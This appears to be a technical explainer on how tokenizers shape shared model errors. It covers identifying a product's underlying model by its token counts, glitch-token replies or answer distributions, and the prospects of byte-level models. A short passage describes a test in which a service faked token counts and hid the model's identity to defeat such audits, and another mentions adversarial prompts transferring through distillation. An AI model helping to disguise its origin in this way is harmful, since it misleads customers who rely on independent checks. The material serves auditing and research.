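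The scoring may also make the models look more alike. An answer counted as right only if it matched the result from Omni Calculator, a website where most of the researchers work. One problem is to estimate the adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kg at six weeks, and the expected answer depends on a formula that the question doesn't give. Models that use another rule of thumb will all be marked wrong.

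Models that fail on the same question can still give different wrong answers. When asked what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly, ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. The right answer is $53,892.27. All three were wrong, but comparing them would have revealed a problem.

### Whether another model family brings independent errors

If a tokenizer caused many errors on ordinary questions, models from the same family should make more similar errors than models from different families. Studies from 2026 have produced conflicting evidence on whether they do.

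*Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that read both images and text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models acting as judges, which choose the better of two answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models the same evidence on 300 claims and asked for a verdict on each. It measured error consistency, which is 0 if two models are right and wrong together as often as their accuracies predict, and 1 if they are always right and wrong on the same claims. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

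| Study | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | Correlation of right and wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Error consistency | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.78, average 0.52 |

Only *Hidden Clones* shows a clear benefit from mixing families, but its 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, small models made rough estimates of quantities, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

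The highest figure in the fact-checking study, 0.78, was for Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Qwen 3.5 27B was less similar to the 9B model from its own family, although the two probably share a tokenizer. The reason seems to be that the models differ in how readily they reach a verdict. For example, one claim named two men as having gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence confirmed the prison sentence but not the names. The 9B model accepted the claim, while both larger models answered that there was not enough information.

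Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a system in which some models propose quotations as evidence and another, the auditor, decides what the quotations show. With Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, the system issued 52 verdicts on claims that Qwen had misjudged alone, and 24 were wrong. With Gemma as the auditor, 32 of 59 were wrong. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that an auditor from another model family made the errors more independent.

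Among the judges, capability mattered more than the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three frontier judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Between frontier models and small open models, the average correlation was 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding judges whose errors are more independent doesn't guarantee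 a better result.

Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation among frontier judges on this set. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how well small models did, and the small models were right only about two thirds of the time on a task where guessing is right half the time. Small models may be a poor guide to what a frontier model finds hard.

Forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one sensible forecaster will surprise the others too. But the paper gives only 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

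Since family names are such an uncertain guide, Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from the text that models write. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could use one model's answer to shorten another's. If *C(x)* is the compressed size of answer *x* and *xy* is both answers joined together, the distance between them is

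D = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

For two answers that each compress to 100 bytes, *D* is 0.2 if they compress to 120 bytes together and 0.9 if they compress to 190. The researchers also shuffled the bytes of every answer and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions accounted for. The remaining distance reflected differences in the order of the text.

Model pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the least similar fifth. After the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was fairly weak, at −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The program compresses bytes and doesn't use the models' tokens, so the result doesn't show whether tokenizers contribute to these differences.

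### The missing variable

The regression by Kim and colleagues includes company, architecture, size, generation and accuracy, but not the tokenizer. Models from the same company or with the same architecture often share a tokenizer, which could account for part of the +0.066 and +0.076 in the table. The regression can't separate this effect from that of shared training data or weights.

The studies that found no family effect suggest at most that sharing a tokenizer doesn't dominate errors on the questions they used, so a tokenizer effect could still exist. Studies that compare tokenizers, such as the one by Lopardo and colleagues, have mostly measured how well each model performs, not whether models fail together. Altıntaş and colleagues don't report a rate of error agreement for TokSuite either.

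Part of this gap would be fairly easy to fill. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are open, so researchers could look up their tokenizers and add "same tokenizer" as a variable in the regression. The most useful pairs would be models from one company with different tokenizers, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and models from different companies that share a tokenizer.

### A real failure that an average hides

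Even that regression could miss a serious tokenizer failure if few questions trigger it. Suppose models A1 and A2 share a tokenizer that garbles a certain kind of product code, and model B has a different tokenizer. In a benchmark of 10,000 questions, 50 contain such a code. Each model gets 20% of the other questions wrong, and any two models fail together on 10% of them. On the 50 questions with codes, A1 and A2 each fail 80% of the time and B fails 20% of the time, independently of one another.

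| Number of questions wrong | With a code | Without a code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 of 50 | 1,990 of 9,950 | 2,030 |
| B | 10 of 50 | 1,990 of 9,950 | 2,000 |
| Both A1 and A2 | 32 of 50 | 995 of 9,950 | 1,027 |
| Both A1 and B | 8 of 50 | 995 of 9,950 | 1,003 |

A1 scores 79.7% and B scores 80.0%, a difference smaller than the sampling error of each score, which is about 0.4 points. The error correlation is 0.38 between A1 and A2 and 0.37 between A1 and B, so the tokenizer would appear to have no effect. But in a warehouse where half of all requests contain these codes, A1 would be wrong half the time and B a fifth of the time.

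Real data show a similar pattern. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* compared models with 54 tokenizers on how well they predict text in many languages. Within each language, the models' results varied more between tokenizers than between training runs with different random starts, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers were the best for at least one language. Looking at all the results together can hide the tokenizer's effect, because differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variation.

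Benchmark designers could avoid the problem by reporting separate results for questions that two tokenizers split very differently. In the invented benchmark, the 50 questions with codes would be enough to show the failure, since A1 gets 40 of them wrong and B only 10.

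## Identifying a product's underlying model by its tokenizer

Two AI products from different companies may run on the same model. If they do, they may share nearly every failure, so a customer who uses one to check the other gets a much less independent opinion than the brand names suggest. Benchmark errors can hint at such a link, as with Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, but analyzing them takes thousands of marked answers from both products. Comparing token counts takes only a few dozen short requests.

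If two products' token counts match across many kinds of text, the products very probably share a tokenizer. They may still run on different models, since developers reuse each other's tokenizers. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because closely related models can produce different counts for the same text.

### Comparing token counts

Most model APIs report how many tokens a request contained. This number covers the user's text and any hidden text that the service adds, such as a system prompt and the markers between messages. If the hidden text stays the same and doesn't affect how the tokenizer splits the user's text, the count that service *E* reports for text *u* is

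count_E(u) = h_E + T(u),

where *h_E* is the number of hidden tokens and *T(u)* is the number of tokens in the user's text. When two services share a tokenizer, *T(u)* is the same for both and cancels out:

count₁(u) − count₂(u) = h₁ − h₂.

The difference is then the same for every text, however long. To test this, an investigator can follow four steps:

1. Choose texts that tokenizers are likely to split differently, including long passages, several languages, code and emoji.
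2. Send each text to both services and record the reported number of input tokens, repeating each request to check that the count is stable.
3. Subtract one service's count from the other's.
4. Check whether the difference is the same for every text.

In this invented example, an unnamed service is compared with two known models, A and B.

| Text | Unnamed service | Model A | Difference | Model B | Difference |
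|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 46 | 6 | 40 | 8 | 38 |
| Short English question | 52 | 12 | 40 | 14 | 38 |
| Short Chinese question | 50 | 10 | 40 | 12 | 38 |
| List of numbers | 130 | 90 | 40 | 92 | 38 |
| Row of emoji | 88 | 48 | 40 | 61 | 27 |
| Python code | 165 | 125 | 40 | 140 | 25 |
| Long Chinese text | 290 | 250 | 40 | 231 | 59 |
| Long English text | 340 | 300 | 40 | 318 | 22 |

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, turns such results into a score:

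s = (texts with the most common difference) / (texts with a valid count from both services).

Model A scores 8/8, or 1, and model B scores 4/8, or 0.5, so the unnamed service probably uses A's tokenizer. On the first four texts alone, B would also have scored 1, because different tokenizers often split a short text into about the same number of tokens.

An ordinary correlation would be a poor substitute for this score. The unnamed service's token counts have a 0.99 correlation with B's simply because long texts have many tokens with any tokenizer.

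### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, an anonymous developer released a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that users tried about 300 times to get the model to reveal its identity but never got a credible answer.

Three days after the release, Xi compared Ox Alpha's token counts with those of other models. Its counts were exactly 75 higher than those of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three short questions, a long Chinese text and a long English text. The difference was the same across a set of 20 texts. Three unrelated models seemed to match on the short questions but not on the set of 20.

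| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short questions | Difference on the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

On the short questions alone, Step-3.7-Flash looked exactly like the two GLM models.

The token counts couldn't show which GLM version Ox Alpha was, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both matched. To narrow this down, Xi compared the context window, output limit and reasoning settings of all 422 models in OpenRouter's catalog. Only GLM-5.3 and "glm-latest", presumably a pointer to the newest GLM model, had the same combination as Ox Alpha.

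On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had identified the right family and version but made no claim about the Flash variant. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new architecture but shares its tokenizer with the other GLM-5 models, so a tokenizer match does not show that two models have the same architecture.

The next day, Xi repeated four of the measurements on the public version of GLM-5.3-Flash, through OpenRouter and Z.ai's API. A short question that had taken 102 tokens with Ox Alpha now took 27, and all four counts were again exactly 75 lower than Ox Alpha's. The extra tokens probably came from a hidden prompt on the anonymous service. When asked, the public version also identified itself as a GLM model.

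The match is convincing, but it is only one case. Other users had already reported the constant difference and traced Ox Alpha to the GLM family. Xi's files from 23 August support the prediction, but Xi did not publish a timestamped copy before Z.ai's announcement.

The counts weren't perfectly reliable either. In a separate run of 16 texts, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens for one text the first time and 20 the second, so Xi excluded that text. An investigator who hadn't repeated the request might have taken the count of 20 as evidence of a different tokenizer.

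### A test on 24 pairs of models

Chen tested the method on 24 pairs of models whose identities were known, all available through OpenRouter in August 2026. In half the pairs, both models came from the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen, and in the other half they came from different families. For each pair, Chen compared the counts for 30 texts three times and averaged the scores.

Chen used 12 development pairs to choose the score above which two models would count as related. Same-family pairs scored between 0.79 and 1.00, and different-family pairs between 0.27 and 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups. Chen then applied the same threshold to the 12 holdout pairs.

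| | Development pairs | Holdout pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with enough data to score | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs recognized | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Different-family pairs rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

The holdout sample is too small to estimate error rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of same-family pairs recognized runs from 15% to 85%, and even the perfect result on different-family pairs is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 34%.

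Half of the holdout pairs had no valid score, for reasons unrelated to their tokenizers. Rate limits excluded three pairs. Two others included Gemini models whose replies often or always came without a token count, and OpenRouter had no version of one model that met the data policy on Chen's account. Chen rightly treats these cases as missing data, because scoring them as zero would have made a blocked request look like evidence that two models were unrelated.

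The method missed Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. The undated versions of both DeepSeek models had scored 0.79 in the development set. A change of vocabulary probably doesn't explain the lower DeepSeek score, since DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models split text identically in the test by Arimbur and colleagues. Differences in the hidden text or in how OpenRouter handled the requests seem more likely, but Chen's data can't show which.

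Xi's rule is stricter than Chen's because it requires the same difference on every text with a stable count. This makes chance matches less likely, but it would probably miss related models more often. Three of Chen's six same-family development pairs had average scores below 1, so they could pass Xi's rule only if unstable counts caused all of their mismatches.

### What a match or mismatch shows

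If two services match across varied texts, they very probably use the same tokenizer and add hidden text in a consistent way. The match is weaker evidence of a shared model when many other models use that tokenizer. For example, Meta's OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but Meta trained OPT separately.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new product runs on a certain open model. If it does, the token counts match half the time, the same rate as for Chen's same-family holdout pairs. If it doesn't, they match only when the product's own model happens to share the tokenizer. For a rarely borrowed tokenizer, with a 2% chance of this, a match raises the probability of a shared model to

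0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02) = 96%.

A match with a popular tokenizer that has a 30% chance of matching by coincidence raises the probability only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 63%. A mismatch with the rare tokenizer lowers the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.98), or 34%, so the customer still couldn't rule out the model. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a match with a rare tokenizer can be much more informative than a mismatch.

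Token counts from closely related models can differ for several reasons. A service may insert hidden text that varies between requests, the platform between the customer and the model may count tokens differently, or the developer may have changed the tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. A mismatch therefore rules out a shared tokenizer only if the investigator can exclude the first two explanations.

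Products that share only a tokenizer may make different errors. If they also share a base model, they have much of their training in common, so they are more likely to fail in the same ways.

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor didn't mention in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

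The first clue was the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which a developer known as Fynn found in a response from Cursor's API within hours of Composer 2's release, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Fynn concluded in a post that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. Çelebi (2026) reproduces the post in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*.

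The second clue was the tokenizer. The blogger cozypet reports in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, analysed Composer 2's tokenizer and posted that it was identical to Kimi's. Du later deleted the post, so this claim rests on second-hand accounts. A match would be fairly strong evidence that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, because there are no reports of other developers borrowing Kimi's tokenizer. It would also be independent of the identifier, which could in principle have been left over from an earlier test.

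Both companies then confirmed the link. On 20 March, Moonshot said from its Kimi account that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used through an authorized partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called not mentioning Kimi in the announcement "a miss" (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026).

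The most detailed confirmation is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing how well candidate models handled code and how efficiently they ran. It then trained the model further, mostly on code, before using reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base, and that Composer 2's benchmark scores differed from Kimi's as a result. The extra training may have removed some of Kimi's errors and added others, but a customer who knew only the brand names would have had no reason to suspect that the two models shared any errors.

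The next version, Composer 2.5, was released in May and started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

In 2024, an error message about request limits also revealed that "gpt2-chatbot", an earlier anonymous model on a public site for comparing models, ran on OpenAI's platform (Willison, 2024, *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*). A leaked name or message like this can be more specific than a token count, but outsiders can't rely on finding one.

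### Replies to glitch tokens

People used tokens to identify models before either of these cases. *Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023) lists a post by the pseudonymous writers janus and jdp on how glitch tokens could reveal the base models behind OpenAI's instruction-following models.

When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT and Text-Davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute", while Text-Davinci-002 answered "disperse". Code-Davinci-002, a base model, often gave both words. Instruction-following models outside the GPT-3.5 series behaved quite differently. The odd replies thus seemed to persist through the training that turned a base model into an assistant.

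Models that share a tokenizer give the same token count for a glitch token but may reply to it differently, so their replies can distinguish them when token counts can't.

The unusual replies also disappear easily. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) note in an update to *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that ChatGPT's seemed to disappear within weeks of the discovery. A repair such as GlitchPatch would remove many such replies without retraining the model. A normal reply therefore doesn't rule out a shared base model, but the same unusual wrong reply from two products is a useful clue.

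### Hidden and false counts

A service can prevent the comparison by not reporting token counts. In Chen's holdout test, 157 successful replies included no token count. A service could also report false counts, which would be easy if it had a copy of another model's tokenizer.

Xi tested whether a service could pass the token test with fake counts. The service was labeled as GLM-5.3 but sent requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2, and it replaced Kimi's token counts with those GLM-5.3 would have reported. The counts matched the real GLM-5.3's on every text, so the service passed. Xi detected the deception only because the model identified itself as Kimi when asked.

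That check would not have worked on Ox Alpha, which never credibly identified itself. An operator who faked the counts and stopped the model from naming itself could defeat both parts of the test.

Token counts are more useful for detecting a change of model when the service reports them honestly. In another of Xi's experiments, a service switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini without changing the name it displayed. Before the switch, its counts were identical to those of the real GLM-5.3. Afterwards, the differences ranged from −7 to 23. The test would probably miss a switch from GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 Nano because both use the same tokenizer.

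### Identifying a model by its answers

Other methods analyse what a model writes, so they don't depend on reported token counts. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour. Bruckner used ten tasks in four languages and repeated each one 15 or 30 times per model. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their preferences differ. Claude Sonnet 5 usually picked 47, for example, while Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time.

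To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers. If *P* and *Q* are the two models' answer distributions and *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, in bits, the divergence is

D = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2.

*D* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose one model always answers 42, while another answers 42 half the time and 47 otherwise. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the entropy of the combined distribution is 0.81, so *D* is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. Bruckner averaged *D* over all tasks and languages.

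The method was fairly good at checking whether a service ran the model it claimed to. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. It was less reliable at identifying a model's family. The model with the most similar answers came from the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

One result suggests that Palmyra X5, which Writer sells as its own model, also has an undisclosed base model. Its answers differed from those of the open model Qwen3-235B by only 0.141. Two halves of the same model's answers typically differed by 0.140, and two different models' answers by 0.463. Bruckner presents this as a statistical similarity, not an accusation. Cursor confirmed its base model, but Writer does not seem to have done so.

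Answer patterns have their own weaknesses. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before answering, because the method needs an immediate reply. The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two hosts, the answers differed more than they did between some pairs of different models.

Heavy additional training can hide a model's origin too. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from a Llama model, but its answers were more like those of Qwen models than those of any Llama model. Fine-tuning usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so token counts might still have revealed the connection to Llama. Answer patterns can distinguish models that share a tokenizer, so investigators have good reason to use both methods.

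## Training without a tokenizer: byte-level models

Token counts can identify a model only because developers use different vocabularies. A byte-level model reads text as raw bytes, which have only 256 possible values, instead of as tokens from a learned vocabulary. A username therefore can't become a glitch token, and no digit is merged into a larger unit.

In matched tests, the best byte-level models do about as well as tokenized ones on ordinary tasks and better on misspelled text and spelling tasks. But no leading laboratory appears to have said that it uses a byte-level model in a product. If all the leading laboratories switched, tokenizers would no longer be a source of differences between their models, but nobody has measured whether the models would then share more mistakes.

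### What longer sequences cost

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes. A text of 4,400 bytes is about 1,000 tokens, so a model that processes every byte takes 4.4 times as many steps. The computation for attention grows faster than the sequence length, because attention compares each position with all earlier ones. It makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 9.7 million for 4,400 bytes, or 19 times as many.

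Google's ByT5 is the simplest design. It maps each byte to one of 256 embeddings, processes every byte in every layer, and writes its answer one byte at a time. Pagnoni and colleagues describe ByT5 as robust to noise and competitive with tokenized models that had four times as much training data, but say it takes a great deal of compute to run. More efficient attention helps only partly, since in large models most of the computation happens in other layers, which also run on every byte.

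*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compares a tokenized model with a plain byte model that uses the same computation per byte. The tokenized model had 760 million parameters in 24 layers. The byte model could have only 210 million parameters in 16 layers, and it did much worse.

### Grouping bytes by how predictable they are

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) saves computation by running its largest part once per group of bytes, called a patch. It works in five steps:

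1. A small language model reads the text and estimates the probability of each possible next byte.
2. Where the next byte is hard to predict, the software starts a new patch.
3. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one internal state.
4. A large transformer, which holds most of the model's layers, processes one state per patch.
5. A small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

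The measure of unpredictability is entropy. If *p(v)* is the estimated probability that the next byte is *v*,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

If one byte has a probability of 99% and another 1%, *H* is 0.08 bits. If 16 bytes are equally likely, *H* is 4 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, only the second case would start a new patch. In the researchers' example, "George R.R. Martin" becomes two patches, "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin", because the rest of the name is easy to guess after "Ge".

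A higher threshold gives longer patches and fewer steps for the large transformer. With 8-byte patches, the 4,400-byte text takes 550 steps, compared with 1,000 for Llama 3's tokens. Tokenized models have less room to lengthen their tokens. When Meta raised the average token length from 3.7 bytes in Llama 2 to 4.4 in Llama 3, the embedding table became four times as large.

Patches also depend on context. Repeated text is easier to predict, so its patches grow longer, and the same word may be split differently when it appears again. To limit this, the researchers cleared the small model's context at every line break in their largest run.

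### Learning where to cut

H-Net, the design by Hwang and colleagues, needs no separate model to place the cuts. An encoder reads the bytes, and at each position *t* the model compares its state with the previous one:

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1})),

where *q* and *k* are learned transformations of the two states. If *p_t* is at least 0.5, a new patch begins. Two similar states with a cosine of 0.8 give a *p_t* of 0.1 and no cut, while a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7 and a cut. Only the state at the start of each patch goes to the large main network. The details of the other bytes reach the decoder through a side connection.

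Training adjusts a model by making small changes and following their effect on the error, but a cut is either there or not. H-Net gets around this by blending the main network's output for each patch with the blended output for the patch before:

z̄_t = P_t z_t + (1 − P_t) z̄_{t−1}.

Here *t* counts patches, *z* is the main network's output and *P* is the score of the cut that began the patch. When *P* is 0.7, the result is 70% the new patch and 30% the old blend. A small change in *P* now changes the result slightly, so training can make a cut more or less likely.

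Without a further constraint, the model might cut after every byte or almost never. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on how often it cuts. With a target of one cut per six bytes, the penalty is 1 at the target and 6 if the model cuts at every byte. In practice, the patches averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6-byte average of GPT-2's tokens. The researchers also put one H-Net inside another, which gave patches of about 7 bytes.

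### Matched comparisons

Pagnoni and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, BLT and one with Llama 3's tokenizer, on the same data with equal computation. The last column shows Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much data. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and CUTE tests spelling and the manipulation of letters and words.

| Test | Llama 3 tokenizer | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
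|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 60.0 | 61.1 | Not given |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag with noise | 56.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| CUTE | 27.5 | 54.1 | 20.0 |

(The paper prints 64.3 for BLT on noisy text, but its five separate scores average 65.1.)

BLT's small lead on the seven benchmarks isn't entirely fair, because lowering, after training, the threshold at which it starts a new patch raised its scores but made it take more steps.

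The gain is much larger on text with noise such as missing letters, repeated letters and random capitals. But Llama 3.1 did almost as well as BLT, so a tokenized model can apparently reach similar robustness with far more data.

The CUTE scores exaggerate the difference. Llama 3.1 scored zero on two tasks where guessing between two words would get half right, so it probably didn't answer in the expected form. Access to letters isn't enough to make a model good at editing them. BLT spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, but it was hardly better than the matched tokenized model at deleting a letter (35.9% against 34.6%) or inserting one (7.6% against 7.5%), and it was worse at deleting whole words.

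BLT also translated better into English from many languages with little training text. It scored 12.7 for Bengali, compared with 4.7 for the tokenized model. It did worse translating from English into Vietnamese, scoring 23.7 against the tokenized model's 28.4.

H-Net's results are stronger but come from smaller models. Hwang and colleagues trained every model on the same English text, about 460 billion bytes, with the same amount of computation. The single H-Net matched the tokenized model. The nested H-Net predicted text better than the tokenized model after 30 billion bytes, and matched a tokenized model twice its size on benchmarks. On a Chinese reasoning test, H-Net scored 66.3 and the tokenized model 59.9. The largest H-Net had 1.6 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether this advantage would hold in a model a hundred times larger.

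Neither paper compares the models on decorative letters. In TokSuite, the ByT5 model had the smallest drop on English spelling mistakes but an average drop on styled text.

### Converting a tokenized model

Training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have started converting existing ones. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) describes converting Ai2's Olmo 3 7B to a byte-level model. The researchers first froze its main layers and trained a new encoder, decoder and cutting module to imitate the original model, including where its tokenizer cuts. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of the amount typically used for training.

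A tokenizer uses the whole text to decide where to split it. It may place a boundary after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", so a byte-level model that has processed only the text up to "Wor" can't determine whether a boundary belongs there. When processing a prompt, Bolmo also uses the next byte to place each boundary, which is enough to reproduce over 99% of the tokenizer's decisions.

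| Average score | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 70.9 |

The researchers added material modelled on CUTE to Bolmo's training data, which helped its character score. Bolmo still beat a version of Olmo 3 that had the same extra training. Three earlier byte-level models, including BLT, scored only 47 to 49 on these tasks, below the tokenized Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that models learn about characters mainly through scale, and that byte-level models do so sooner.

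Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3. It becomes faster than Olmo 3 when its patches average about 6.6 bytes. These speeds are for one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many at once.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, without grouping bytes into patches. Its vocabulary already contained the 256 single bytes, so they deleted every longer text token, kept the main layers and trained the model further for 179 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Early in training, the model could read Chinese but translated none of 12 English terms into it, and by the end it translated all 12 correctly.

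The converted model was statistically indistinguishable from the original on four of seven benchmarks without reasoning. It scored 4 to 6 points lower on some others. Its CUTE score rose from 75.2 to 84.0, and its score on a similar Chinese test rose from 81.6 to 93.9. But it generated Chinese text at a quarter of the original speed, took 6.5 times as long to process a 64,000-byte prompt, and lost some knowledge of Chinese characters, such as how to pronounce them.

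The byte-level model had its own problems. A Chinese character takes three bytes, and a model that picks them one at a time can produce a combination that isn't a character. The usual penalty for repeating a token didn't work, presumably because almost any text soon uses most of the common bytes. Before further training, 46% of the model's answers contained repeated sequences, compared with 6% for a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues haven't released the weights, so outsiders can't check these results.

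### Adoption in 2026

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied on tokenizers. The May 2026 revision of *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still calls tokenization almost universal. Anthropic switched to a new tokenizer in 2026, which suggests that it isn't close to moving to byte-level models.

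The public byte-level models are fairly small. Meta has published BLT's code, and the German company Aleph Alpha announced two models in *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B*, one of them trained from scratch in English and German. The University of Hong Kong and SambaNova built EvaByte, a plain byte model with 6.5 billion parameters. They claim in *EvaByte* that it rivals tokenized models trained on five times as much data. EvaByte trailed Olmo 3 in every category Minixhofer and colleagues tested, though Olmo 3 probably had much more training.

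Minixhofer and colleagues think adoption of byte-level models has been slow because developers keep improving the data and training of tokenized models, and a byte-level model trained from scratch has to match those improvements. Converting an existing tokenized model to a byte-level one would remove much of that obstacle.

### Would byte-level models fail together?

If every developer trained models on bytes, failures caused by each developer's own token vocabulary, such as glitch tokens and the fourth-digit error, should disappear. But any weakness in how bytes represent text could then affect all the models.

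Every plain byte model would process 1.8 times as many units for the Marathi sentence about the market as for its English translation. Today, an Amharic or Odia speaker can look for a tokenizer that suits the language, but if every provider used plain bytes, switching wouldn't change the count. Patches might reduce the gap between languages, but Minixhofer and colleagues say it isn't clear by how much.

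Lookalike letters are another possible shared weakness. The Latin "a" is the single byte 97, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is the pair 208 and 176. Every byte-level model would receive different bytes for the two letters and would have to learn that they look the same to people. However, a developer could convert styled letters to plain ones before the model reads the bytes, as XGLM's tokenizer does, though this would leave Cyrillic letters unchanged. Models whose developers chose different conversion rules would still have different weaknesses.

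Using the same set of bytes would also make it easier to train one model to copy another. A tokenized teacher may assign a probability to "low" as one token when its student has only "lo" and "w", so their predictions don't line up. Two byte-level models both predict the next of 256 bytes, so the student can match the teacher exactly. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) presents this as a major advantage, especially for languages with little training data. But a student may copy mistakes along with skills. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, training on another model's answers made adversarial prompts more likely to transfer, even though the tokenizers differed. Exact copying might spread more errors, but this is conjecture.

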